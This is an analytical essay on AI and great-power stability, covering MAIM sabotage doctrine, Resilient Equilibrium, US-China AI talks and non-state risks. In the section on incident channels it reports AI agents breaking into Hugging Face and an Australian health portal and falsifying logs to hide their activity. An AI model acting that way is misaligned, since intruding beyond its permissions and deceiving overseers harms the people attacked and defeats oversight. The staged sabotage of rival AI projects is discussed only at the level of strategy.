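An AI-directed attack on a country's networks might leave minutes to respond, and governments might let their own systems respond without waiting for a person. That would be worse than the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to question the missile warning. A suspected bid for dominance would leave more time, probably months, but governments would need much of it to find out what was happening.

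METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how long this takes. Even with an invitation, about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data, METR needed eleven weeks to produce an estimate, which ranged from 1.3 to 3. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about half in eleven weeks. An intelligence service working against a hostile government would know less and probably take longer.

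Anthropic's cooperation did not solve the problem either, because the company removed the evidence that would have helped outsiders check the result. Rival governments would face the same trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons inspections. The evidence most likely to reassure a rival about the pace of research could also help it catch up.

### What pace would be too fast?

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than its rival needs to catch up and prepare a defence. Suppose the rival trails by seven months and needs 24 months to build a defence, about as long as a Soviet missile base took. The rival then needs 31 months in total, so it is safe if the leader needs 36 months to prepare an attack. If AI makes everything twice as fast, the leader needs 18 months and the rival 15.5, so the rival is still safe. But if AI halves only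 the leader's time, while the rival's budgets, construction and talks with allies take as long as before, the leader needs 18 months, the rival still needs 31, and the leader wins.

The precedents would therefore not hold for AI if leaders could arm much faster than their rivals could respond, whatever the pace of AI research. Nobody has measured how long arming or responding would take with AI weapons. METR's twofold figure concerns research at one company, and most of the delays Mazarr describes would slow the leader as well as its rivals.

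On the evidence of late 2026, AI already moves too fast for rivals that need twenty years to unite, as France's enemies did, or twenty-five to agree on limits, as the superpowers did. States with survivable nuclear forces need less time, because they only have to keep those forces survivable. A leader could probably outrun them only if the speed-up in AI lasted several years and spread from research to factories. States without such forces are in a much weaker position, because a speed-up in software alone could overwhelm their networks.

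Rivals could also try to shorten the time they need to agree on limits. The devices that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips could take on new rules with each software update, perhaps every three months, so limits could change almost as quickly as the technology. The devices could also require several states to approve any very large training run. But the rivals would first have to design the devices together and install them in most of the world's AI chips, starting before they knew whether a runaway was coming.

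## Would threats to sabotage rival AI projects keep the peace?

A government that cannot match a rival's AI in time, or agree with the rival on limits, might try to stop the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned this idea into a strategy, which they named MAIM to echo MAD. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to discourage any state from trying to dominate the others through AI.

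### How MAIM would work

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is not. If the American developers lose control of their AI, it may destroy China along with everyone else. If they keep control, the United States may be able to conquer China as the Spanish conquered the Aztecs. American promises to be careful and to be peaceful would each address only one of these dangers. China therefore has a reason to interfere whatever the Americans say, and the United States would have the same reason if China were ahead.

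A state would start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly degrade its training runs, then openly attack its computers. If these measures failed, it could physically attack data centres or their power supplies, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival several chances to back down. According to David Abecassis's MIRI essay on red lines, it also lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

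Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect such threats to be stable without further work. They want states to tell one another which projects they would consider dangerous and how they would respond. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and they want states to avoid hardening their projects against attack, much as the ABM Treaty kept the superpowers from defending their territories against missiles. Later, inspections could replace some of the spying, and a jointly controlled off-switch could stop a dangerous project without an attack.

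Wildeford and Delaney complain that MAIM mixes a prediction with a recommendation. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, agreed and separated the two. The prediction is that states will threaten one another's AI projects, because the projects are vulnerable and the stakes are high. The recommendation is that states should keep the projects vulnerable even when they could protect them.

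### Can anyone carry out the threat?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that an attacker has easier options. They argue that the leading projects need data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily, that most AI companies have poor security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

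This answer works well for training very large models, which needs many closely connected chips, but less well for fully automated AI research, the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to prevent, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Much of that research consists of running finished models and small experiments, which a country can spread over many sites. If ten huge sites held 60 percent of a country's AI computing and several hundred smaller ones held the rest, an attack that destroyed all ten would leave 40 percent. If the country had been doubling its computing every year and could resume at that pace, it would recover in about 16 months.

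Abecassis doubts that cyberattacks would do even that much damage. The Stuxnet worm, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware varies from site to site, and different organisations run it. Operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power before it spread.

Better defences would also make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A leader could use its own AI to repair its networks, so its rivals might lose their milder options just as its lead became alarming.

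### Where would the line be?

The RAND critics also saw no obvious threshold at which to attack. They feared that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single unmistakable event.

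Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as a red line, and they argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. States can clarify vague lines by talking, and if that fails, they can use an early, mild act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

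Vague threats probably do protect power grids, but attacking a foreign grid is not a normal business activity. AI companies gradually automate more of their research for ordinary commercial reasons. METR needed eleven weeks of access to Anthropic to estimate how much this automation was speeding up the company's work, so a foreign government would struggle to know when to object.

Sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, because the victim may not recognise it. A developer that blames a failed training run on a software fault learns nothing about anyone's red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage is enough to deter. But an attack can serve as a warning only if the victim knows it was attacked.

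Abecassis objects that drawing the line at a recursion would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would still have time to act, and that inspections could eventually support earlier lines. Abecassis had already called this kind of reasoning circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, a state would have to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, which he calls unprecedented.

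Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival's hostile intentions are clear if it hardens its project and refuses to talk despite several mild attacks. But American officials drew the same conclusion when Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors, and they were wrong. A state whose laboratories are already under attack has good reasons to hide them even if it has no plan to dominate anyone.

### Is delay enough to deter?

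The RAND critics noticed that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it may lose nothing by trying for dominance. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to a state, the present situation is worth 0, and sabotage works 90 percent of the time. Trying is worth 1 on average, so the threat of losing the project does not deter the state.

A saboteur could add a penalty beyond the loss of the state's project. In this example, a penalty slightly above 1.1 would be enough, but if sabotage works only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 10. Less reliable sabotage therefore requires a larger threat, which comes closer to war. Abecassis describes this as a move from denial, which makes an action fail, to punishment, which harms the state that takes it. He notes that strategists often consider denial the more stable of the two.

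Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that races anyway has to spend heavily on protection. If protection costs 2, racing is no longer worthwhile when sabotage works 90 percent of the time, but it still is when sabotage works half the time. They also think MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether, because slowing a bid for dominance gives other states time to respond.

It is uncertain how long sabotage would delay an AI project. A developer whose training run goes wrong can restart from its last good copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both countries continued, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

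A delay could still matter if the gap between rivals is what makes AI dangerous, as the commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued. On this view, even stealing a leader's model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. If a follower is seven months behind, stopping the leader for seven months lets the follower catch up. But the leader can sabotage the follower too, and if both lose seven months, the gap is unchanged. The delay would then only give both more time, which helps if they use it to agree on limits or make their AI safer.

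### Would sabotage lead to war?

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the target can deter the saboteur. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to a serious risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by hardening and concealing its AI projects and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

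Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They also reject the RAND critics' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that sabotage is self-defence against a rival's aggressive bid for dominance.

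Rivals would have a motive for sabotage even without a doctrine of threatening it, but such a doctrine can make the danger worse. A state that wants its threat to be credible has to prepare the attack in peacetime, probably by hiding software in its rival's networks. The rival may be unable to tell whether that software is meant for a data centre or a city's power grid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. In such a crisis, sabotage of a data centre could easily look like the opening attack of a war.

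Nuclear history gives some idea of when governments carry out such threats. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell considered the idea of threatening the Soviet Union while only America had the bomb, and that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. They decided against it, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have deterred each other since. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States bombed it in 2025, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

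Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 shows that a physical attack on a nuclear power does not always bring a nuclear response, but the two countries were already at war. Between the United States and China, covert sabotage seems quite likely if either expects to fall far behind. A peacetime threat to bomb data centres would be much harder to believe.

### Does MAIM turn MAD upside down?

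Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". MAD left neither side anything to gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM states are meant to strike before the other side has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAD is built on retaliation and MAIM on pre-emption, but they think critics should not judge one by the standards of the other.

MAIM's saboteur acts because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. That makes the attack preventive, so calling it "pre-emption" is misleading.

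*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast with nuclear weapons into a formula. Suppose a first strike costs *I*, succeeds with probability *π*, and brings retaliation that costs *D* if it fails. A state strikes only if victory is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a state with a 90 percent chance of success strikes when victory is worth more than about 12, while a state with a 10 percent chance strikes only when it is worth more than 910. Weapons that can survive an attack keep *π* low, so striking first is almost never worthwhile.

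The formula assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting, because under MAD a state that waits survives. The paper argues that waiting would not be safe in a race for human-level AI, because the winner would dominate and the loser could not retaliate. In the example with a 90 percent chance, a state that expects to lose more than 11 by waiting should strike even if victory brings it nothing. The claim that the loser could not retaliate is too strong for a country with missile submarines. But a government would have a reason to strike if it believed the claim, even wrongly.

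MAIM does resemble MAD in that each side leaves something valuable exposed. A state that lost a data centre could destroy one of its attacker's in return. This threat restrains two states with similar AI industries, but not a state like Russia, which has much less to lose. MAIM also differs from MAD in that a state can provoke an attack just by improving its AI, whereas the superpowers' cities were safe as long as neither side attacked.

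The old balance of power offers closer parallels. The railways that alarmed German leaders before 1914 were on Russia's own territory, as a country's data centres are today. MAIM is more limited than Germany's response, because it aims to stop a project rather than defeat a state. The German equivalent would have been to wreck the railways in Poland. Russia would almost certainly have treated that as a serious matter, and it could have rebuilt the railways.

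Preventive action sometimes succeeded. The coalition of 1701 largely achieved its aim of keeping one king from ruling both France and Spain, after more than a decade of war. Frederick II had less success in 1756, when he invaded Saxony to strike before his enemies did and brought France into the war against him under a treaty that was only defensive.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposed an alternative in February 2026, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

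- Restraint: the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- Intelligence: each learns as much as it can about the other's AI, and gets better at detecting misuse, loss of control and the source of an attack.
- Parity: each keeps investing in AI and putting it to use, so that neither falls decisively behind.
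- Resilience: each hides, disperses and defends its AI systems, and prepares its power grids, networks and population to cope with disruption.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He wants each state to keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar proposal, also drawing on what stabilised the Cold War. It recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

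| | MAD | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What provokes an attack | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance | An attack, with AI or by other means |
| What states leave exposed | Their cities | Their AI projects | Nothing, if they can avoid it |
| What each state most needs to know | That its own forces would survive | How close its rival is to dominance | How far ahead its rival is, and whether its own systems would survive |

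The two AI proposals disagree most sharply over protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja see hardening as a warning sign because it shelters a possible bid for dominance, while Mazarr finds it reassuring because it removes the temptation to attack. Each view is right under its own assumption about the pace of AI. Protecting data centres mostly prevents a needless war if progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, but it shields the leading project if that project can suddenly pull far ahead of its rivals.

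Resilient Equilibrium also has internal tensions. Each state wants to see as much as possible of the other's AI while hiding its own, and they cannot both succeed. Pursuing parity is hard to distinguish from racing, because if each side invests enough to be sure of not falling behind, each will think the other is trying to get ahead. This recreates the security dilemma.

### If one side leaps ahead

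Mazarr considers a sudden leap unlikely but says his strategy has "shock absorbers" if one comes. After such a leap, parity would have failed, and good intelligence would only tell the follower how far behind it was. The promise not to attack would be hardest to keep, because the follower might have only a short time when sabotage could still work. The leader's promise of restraint would be worth little once nobody could enforce it.

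That leaves resilience. A July 2026 RAND report argues that in plausible intermediate scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience could help countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. Resilience helps if the leader's advantage is mostly economic, or if its own AI causes disasters at home. Against a leader that wants to dominate, the follower would still need a second-strike capability. Resilient Equilibrium therefore gives nuclear powers a reasonable chance of surviving a rival's leap in AI, but offers most other states little unless a nuclear power protects them.

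MAIM gives a follower something to do before the leap is complete. Its defenders can fairly say that a pledge never to interfere would be reckless if a runaway were visibly under way. But MAIM works only if the follower recognises the runaway in time and the leader accepts sabotage without going to war. States could combine the two proposals by pledging not to interfere with ordinary AI projects, while leaving fully automated AI research open to sabotage. They would still have to agree on what counts as fully automated research and allow enough inspection to check.

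Threats of sabotage would probably not keep the peace as a general rule of conduct. MAIM mostly resembles preventive attack under the balance of power. The main thing it takes from the Cold War is its agreement to leave AI projects exposed. Resilient Equilibrium is much closer to MAD as the superpowers practised it once their forces were secure and they could watch each other by satellite, although it has to rely on nuclear weapons because AI does not yet provide a substitute. With working inspections and a joint off-switch, MAIM would have more in common with the Concert of Europe. Under the Concert, Britain and France used limited force against the Dutch at Antwerp in 1832 without starting a wider war, but they had first agreed with the other great powers on where the border should be.

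## Could the leading AI states run a concert?

Britain and France could safely use force at Antwerp because the great powers had already agreed on Belgium's border. The United States and China have no comparable agreement about AI, but their leaders met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. For these talks to become a concert, the two governments would have to consult each other before either made a major change in AI, and settle such changes jointly.

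### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Their first agreement concerned nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan (2026) recalls in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The statement covered only that decision, so AI could still recommend targets or filter the warnings leaders see. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches missiles on its own. Those governments have not formally promised never to build such a machine.

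Under President Trump the talks widened to AI in general, which his administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. The two governments have given different accounts of each of the 2026 meetings.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump said he and Xi had discussed "guardrails"; the White House did not confirm any new dialogue | The leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
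| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next session by November; a channel for reporting "SI incidents"; both sides will use the term "super intelligence" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next session in November; a channel for AI incidents; no mention of terminology |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump announced "joint guardrails"; his Treasury Secretary said humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for human control of AI; no mention of guardrails or military decisions |

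The American and Chinese accounts of September are similar. Both mention a dialogue and an incident channel, and neither mentions any limit on AI. The American account comes from a White House fact sheet reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

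The accounts of Shenzhen differ much more. Trump told reporters on 20 November that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set up guardrails together. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. In the Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Trump asks only for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

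The agreement on military decisions is just as vague. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first says that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and later that no major operation should begin without a human. The second version would let AI pick targets by itself once a commander had approved the operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China may well accept some version of it, since Xi has often called for human control of AI, but it is not yet clear which version governments would be held to.

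Relations over technology have worsened since. On 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", meaning American limits on chip sales. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

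### A hotline without limits

Lonergan recommends judging the September measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. She argues that they are not arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI work, change the balance between the two, or provide for enforcement or verification.

This category is modest but has some value. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and took nine more years to agree on limits for missiles and missile defences. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the American–Chinese relationship allows.

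Nobody has announced which incidents the new channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts by itself) breaking into computers in either country. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo says each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

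The channel would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. Suppose an AI agent disables hospitals in one country, and that country's government thinks an accident in a rival's laboratory and an attack by the rival are equally likely causes. The rival is known to report nine out of ten accidents, and would pass off two out of ten attacks as accidents. If the rival reports an accident, the chance that it attacked falls from 50 percent to about 18 percent. But if the rival would disguise nine out of ten attacks, its report leaves the chance at 50 percent.

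Silence from the more honest rival raises the estimated chance that an incident was a deliberate attack to about 89 percent. That inference is dangerous if the rival is silent only because it does not know what its own AI has done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Without good reporting inside each country, an incident channel could therefore make some accidents look more deliberate than they would with no channel.

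A channel also has to stay open when relations are bad, because that is when the two militaries most need to understand each other. The US and Chinese navies and air forces have met for years to discuss safety at sea, and in November 2026 they reviewed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China cancelled these talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

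### How close is this to the Concert?

The powers of 1815 claimed a special duty to manage Europe, required joint consent to territorial changes, met to settle disputes and preferred conservative governments. Their practice of meeting has the clearest counterpart today. Three summits in a year is a lot, and officials hold separate talks on trade, military crises and AI. Xi also called for regular high-level exchanges at a three-way meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, but that meeting produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

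The two governments partly accept that they have special status. Bessent called them the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" when he explained why they needed more transparency. In Washington, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Yet China also insists that AI should be governed mainly through the United Nations. When a reporter asked whether a two-country dialogue marked a change of policy, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated this position and said China was also willing to talk to the Americans (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

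Neither government has accepted joint consent, the most important of the principles. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. A member of the Concert that seized a province without the others' consent would have broken its main rule, but the United States broke no rule because it and China have none about who may change the balance in AI or how. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

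The principle about forms of government has almost reversed since the eastern monarchies claimed a right to suppress revolutions. China wants a promise that nobody will interfere with its government. In September its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China's idea of respect includes respect for each country's choice of social system, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a Chinese state-media supplement in the Los Angeles Times. Such a promise would probably be easier to build a concert on, since the quarrel at Troppau over intervention weakened the old one.

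### What might hold a concert together

The leaders of 1815 feared revolution and another Napoleon. The nearest equivalents now are AI that escapes human control, and terrorists or criminals who misuse it. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, and the Chinese account of the September summit mentions preventing misuse. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that the two countries could share good practice in cybersecurity and coordinate against terrorist use of AI, even if a joint slowdown is out of reach.

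The Concert's history suggests that shared fear unites states less than one might expect. The powers feared revolution but still disagreed about what to do when one broke out. Lonergan notes that China worries about AI as a threat to the ruling party as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore see an AI system that helped dissidents as a dangerous loss of control, while Washington might see it as free speech.

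Nuclear weapons are the most promising area for agreement. Both countries would suffer from an error in either one's warning system, and a ban on letting machines order a launch would not require either to give up anything it seems to want. Perry World House thinks people overstate the problem of AI's rapid progress, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. If so, an agreement made now could remain relevant for some time. This argument is much stronger for command systems, which change slowly, than for cyberattacks, where a government can start using a better model within days.

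### What is missing

Each of the three concerts Jervis counted followed the defeat of a would-be hegemon by states that had fought as allies. The United States and China have no recent experience of this kind. In September they recalled being allies in the Second World War, but that was more than eighty years ago. An AI disaster might also push them to work together. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA he expects fatal AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophe "forces everyone to reconsider". A concert formed that way would come too late to prevent that catastrophe.

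Each side also still hopes to win. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China aims in its latest five-year plan for "the commanding heights" of science and technology. The strongest powers were content with the Vienna settlement, as Slantchev stresses, but in AI nobody is content with the present distribution. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both a reason to keep competing.

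Chinese officials therefore suspect that calls to slow down would protect an American lead. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, but also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry replied that "fear-mongering" would only hamper sound governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint pause would leave China as far behind as before and take away time it might have used to catch up. Bessent reinforced the suspicion when he said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to stay ahead.

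The United States also distrusts China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a 2026 White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American AI. An American official could reasonably fear that China would agree to a pause and use it to catch up by theft.

Countries in unequal positions can still make a deal. The Interim Agreement of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, which accepted this partly because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. The United States could similarly ease its limits on chip exports to China in return for Chinese limits on dangerous kinds of training. But this deal would be harder to verify, because the superpowers could count launchers by satellite, while neither country can yet check what the other's chips are doing.

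Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", which needs much less trust. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. This would help with accidents inside one country, but it would not stop either from racing for a decisive strategic advantage.

### What other states would lose

Under a two-power concert, every other country would learn the rules only after they were set. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government's health data portals. The American–Chinese channel, as described, would not require anyone to tell Australia about such an incident. Other countries would also have little say over which models they could buy or which chips their data centres could rent out.

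The leading powers might also bargain over smaller states, as the European powers did over Poland. Taiwan is the obvious worry, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. In Shenzhen the American and Chinese leaders discussed Taiwan and AI at the same meeting, and according to the Chinese account, Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. That has long been American policy, and there is no evidence that the two governments have traded one issue for the other, but a concert would give them regular opportunities to do so.

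China stands to gain from speaking for the countries left out of a concert. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in poorer parts of the world, according to Asia Times (2026). The partnerships give those countries another supplier, but they may also turn them into a bloc that depends on China without giving them a voice.

### The case for and against a modern concert

The best-known recent proposal is *The New Concert of Powers* (2021), by the American foreign-policy scholars Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan. They wanted China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States to form a permanent steering group with a headquarters but no votes or binding rules. Members would seek consensus on crises and new problems, and leave the United Nations and other bodies to carry out decisions. Haass and Kupchan chose the Concert of Europe as a model because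 it included powers with different political systems and worked informally.

A concert's small membership and informality both suit AI. An agreement needs the consent of the states able to wreck it, and few states are at the AI frontier. A small group can also revise an informal understanding much faster than 190 countries can amend a treaty.

The main objection is that members may not want the order the concert is supposed to protect. Haass and Kupchan expected their concert to favour existing borders, but Russia, one of its six proposed members, invaded Ukraine less than a year later. Regular meetings might have clarified what Russia wanted, but they could not have made it content with its existing borders. The problem is worse for AI, which has no agreed equivalent of a border. A concert would first have to define a major change, perhaps as a training run above a certain size or fully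 automated AI research, and then get two rivals to accept that each could object to the other's.

The number of powers also matters. When France wanted influence over Belgium in 1831, Britain could threaten war knowing that three other powers also opposed France. If the United States and China disagree, no third AI power is strong enough to tip the balance, so a concert of two could press a member to comply only through the threats each already makes.

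Other states could supply some of that pressure. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes the chips, and Japan and South Korea make other essential parts. They could refuse to supply a leader that broke the rules, though refusing the United States would be very risky for countries that rely on it for protection. Including these states in the concert would slow agreement, but it would add a means of enforcement that neither leading power controls alone.

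## What changes when companies, individuals and AI systems hold the power?

A concert over AI would consist of governments, as the old one did. A government has territory to lose, armed forces that usually obey it, and a capital where rivals can deliver a threat. The historical orders had two to five governments as their main members. Deterrence requires that the victim can identify the attacker, and that the attacker has something to lose and can restrain whoever would carry out the attack. A company, a lone terrorist or an AI system may fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

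### Companies that governments depend on

Governments paid for and owned the first nuclear weapons, but private companies develop the leading AI models. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025. These figures exaggerate the gap, since much private investment does not pay for research and the federal figure excludes defence research. Segal also points out that the laboratories understand their models better than regulators do, so a government may be slow to learn of a breakthrough even in its own country.

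Companies could use this position against states, for example by cutting off a small country's access to models during a dispute over taxes. They are much weaker against their own governments, which have police and courts. From late 2025 into early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government could punish Anthropic but still needed its Claude model, which the American military was using in operations in Iran at the time.

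The East India Company, a British trading firm, is an older example of a company with the power of a state. It had its own army, which defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, during the Seven Years' War, and it went on to govern much of India. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but did not end its rule until 1858. The British government did eventually control it, but this did little to help the people the company had conquered.

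For deterrence, a company can count as part of its home state as long as that state can control it. A foreign government that fears an American laboratory has to deal with the US government, which may not want to restrain a company it relies on. Rivals may treat Chinese companies as part of the Chinese state anyway, because China has spent a decade on a plan to move technologies such as AI quickly from companies to its armed forces.

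### People whom threats do not reach

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the models without permission and train away their safeguards, and the developers cannot recall them. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes an intense debate over such models, particularly Chinese ones that are cheaper than the leading American models and almost as good. Since open models trail the best models by months, keeping the best ones private only delays the spread of their capabilities.

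Criminal law deters most people from mass murder, and most would not attempt it anyway. The law does not deter someone who expects to die in the attempt or never to be caught. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) builds a general argument on this. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass.

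Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

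Suppose each person able to cause such a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The annual risk is about 0.1 percent if 1,000 people have the means and about 63 percent if a million do. Under the balance of power, an additional great power was at least a possible ally, but here each additional person only adds risk. Nobody knows whether AI will ever give so many people the means, and the trial of novices doing laboratory work with AI did not show that it had begun to.

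Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need much more effective preventive policing, much stronger global governance, or both. He imagines everyone wearing a device that sends video and sound to monitoring stations, and recognises that such a system could serve a tyrant. Several powers could each police their own territory, so his argument does not strictly require a hegemon. But a single state that policed badly would endanger all the others, so each would have a strong reason for the kind of interference in others' domestic affairs that divided the Concert at Troppau.

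### Spreading defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a less intrusive answer in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for "defensive", among other words. Societies would speed up the development of technologies that make attacks harder, such as air filters, early detection of new diseases, software that a computer can prove correct, and infrastructure that keeps working when part of it fails. One of his historical examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free without a powerful protector.

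Defences of this kind deter by denial, so they work even against an unidentified attacker who does not fear punishment. If they stopped 99 percent of the attempts in the example with a million people, the annual risk would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent, which would still be dangerous over a century.

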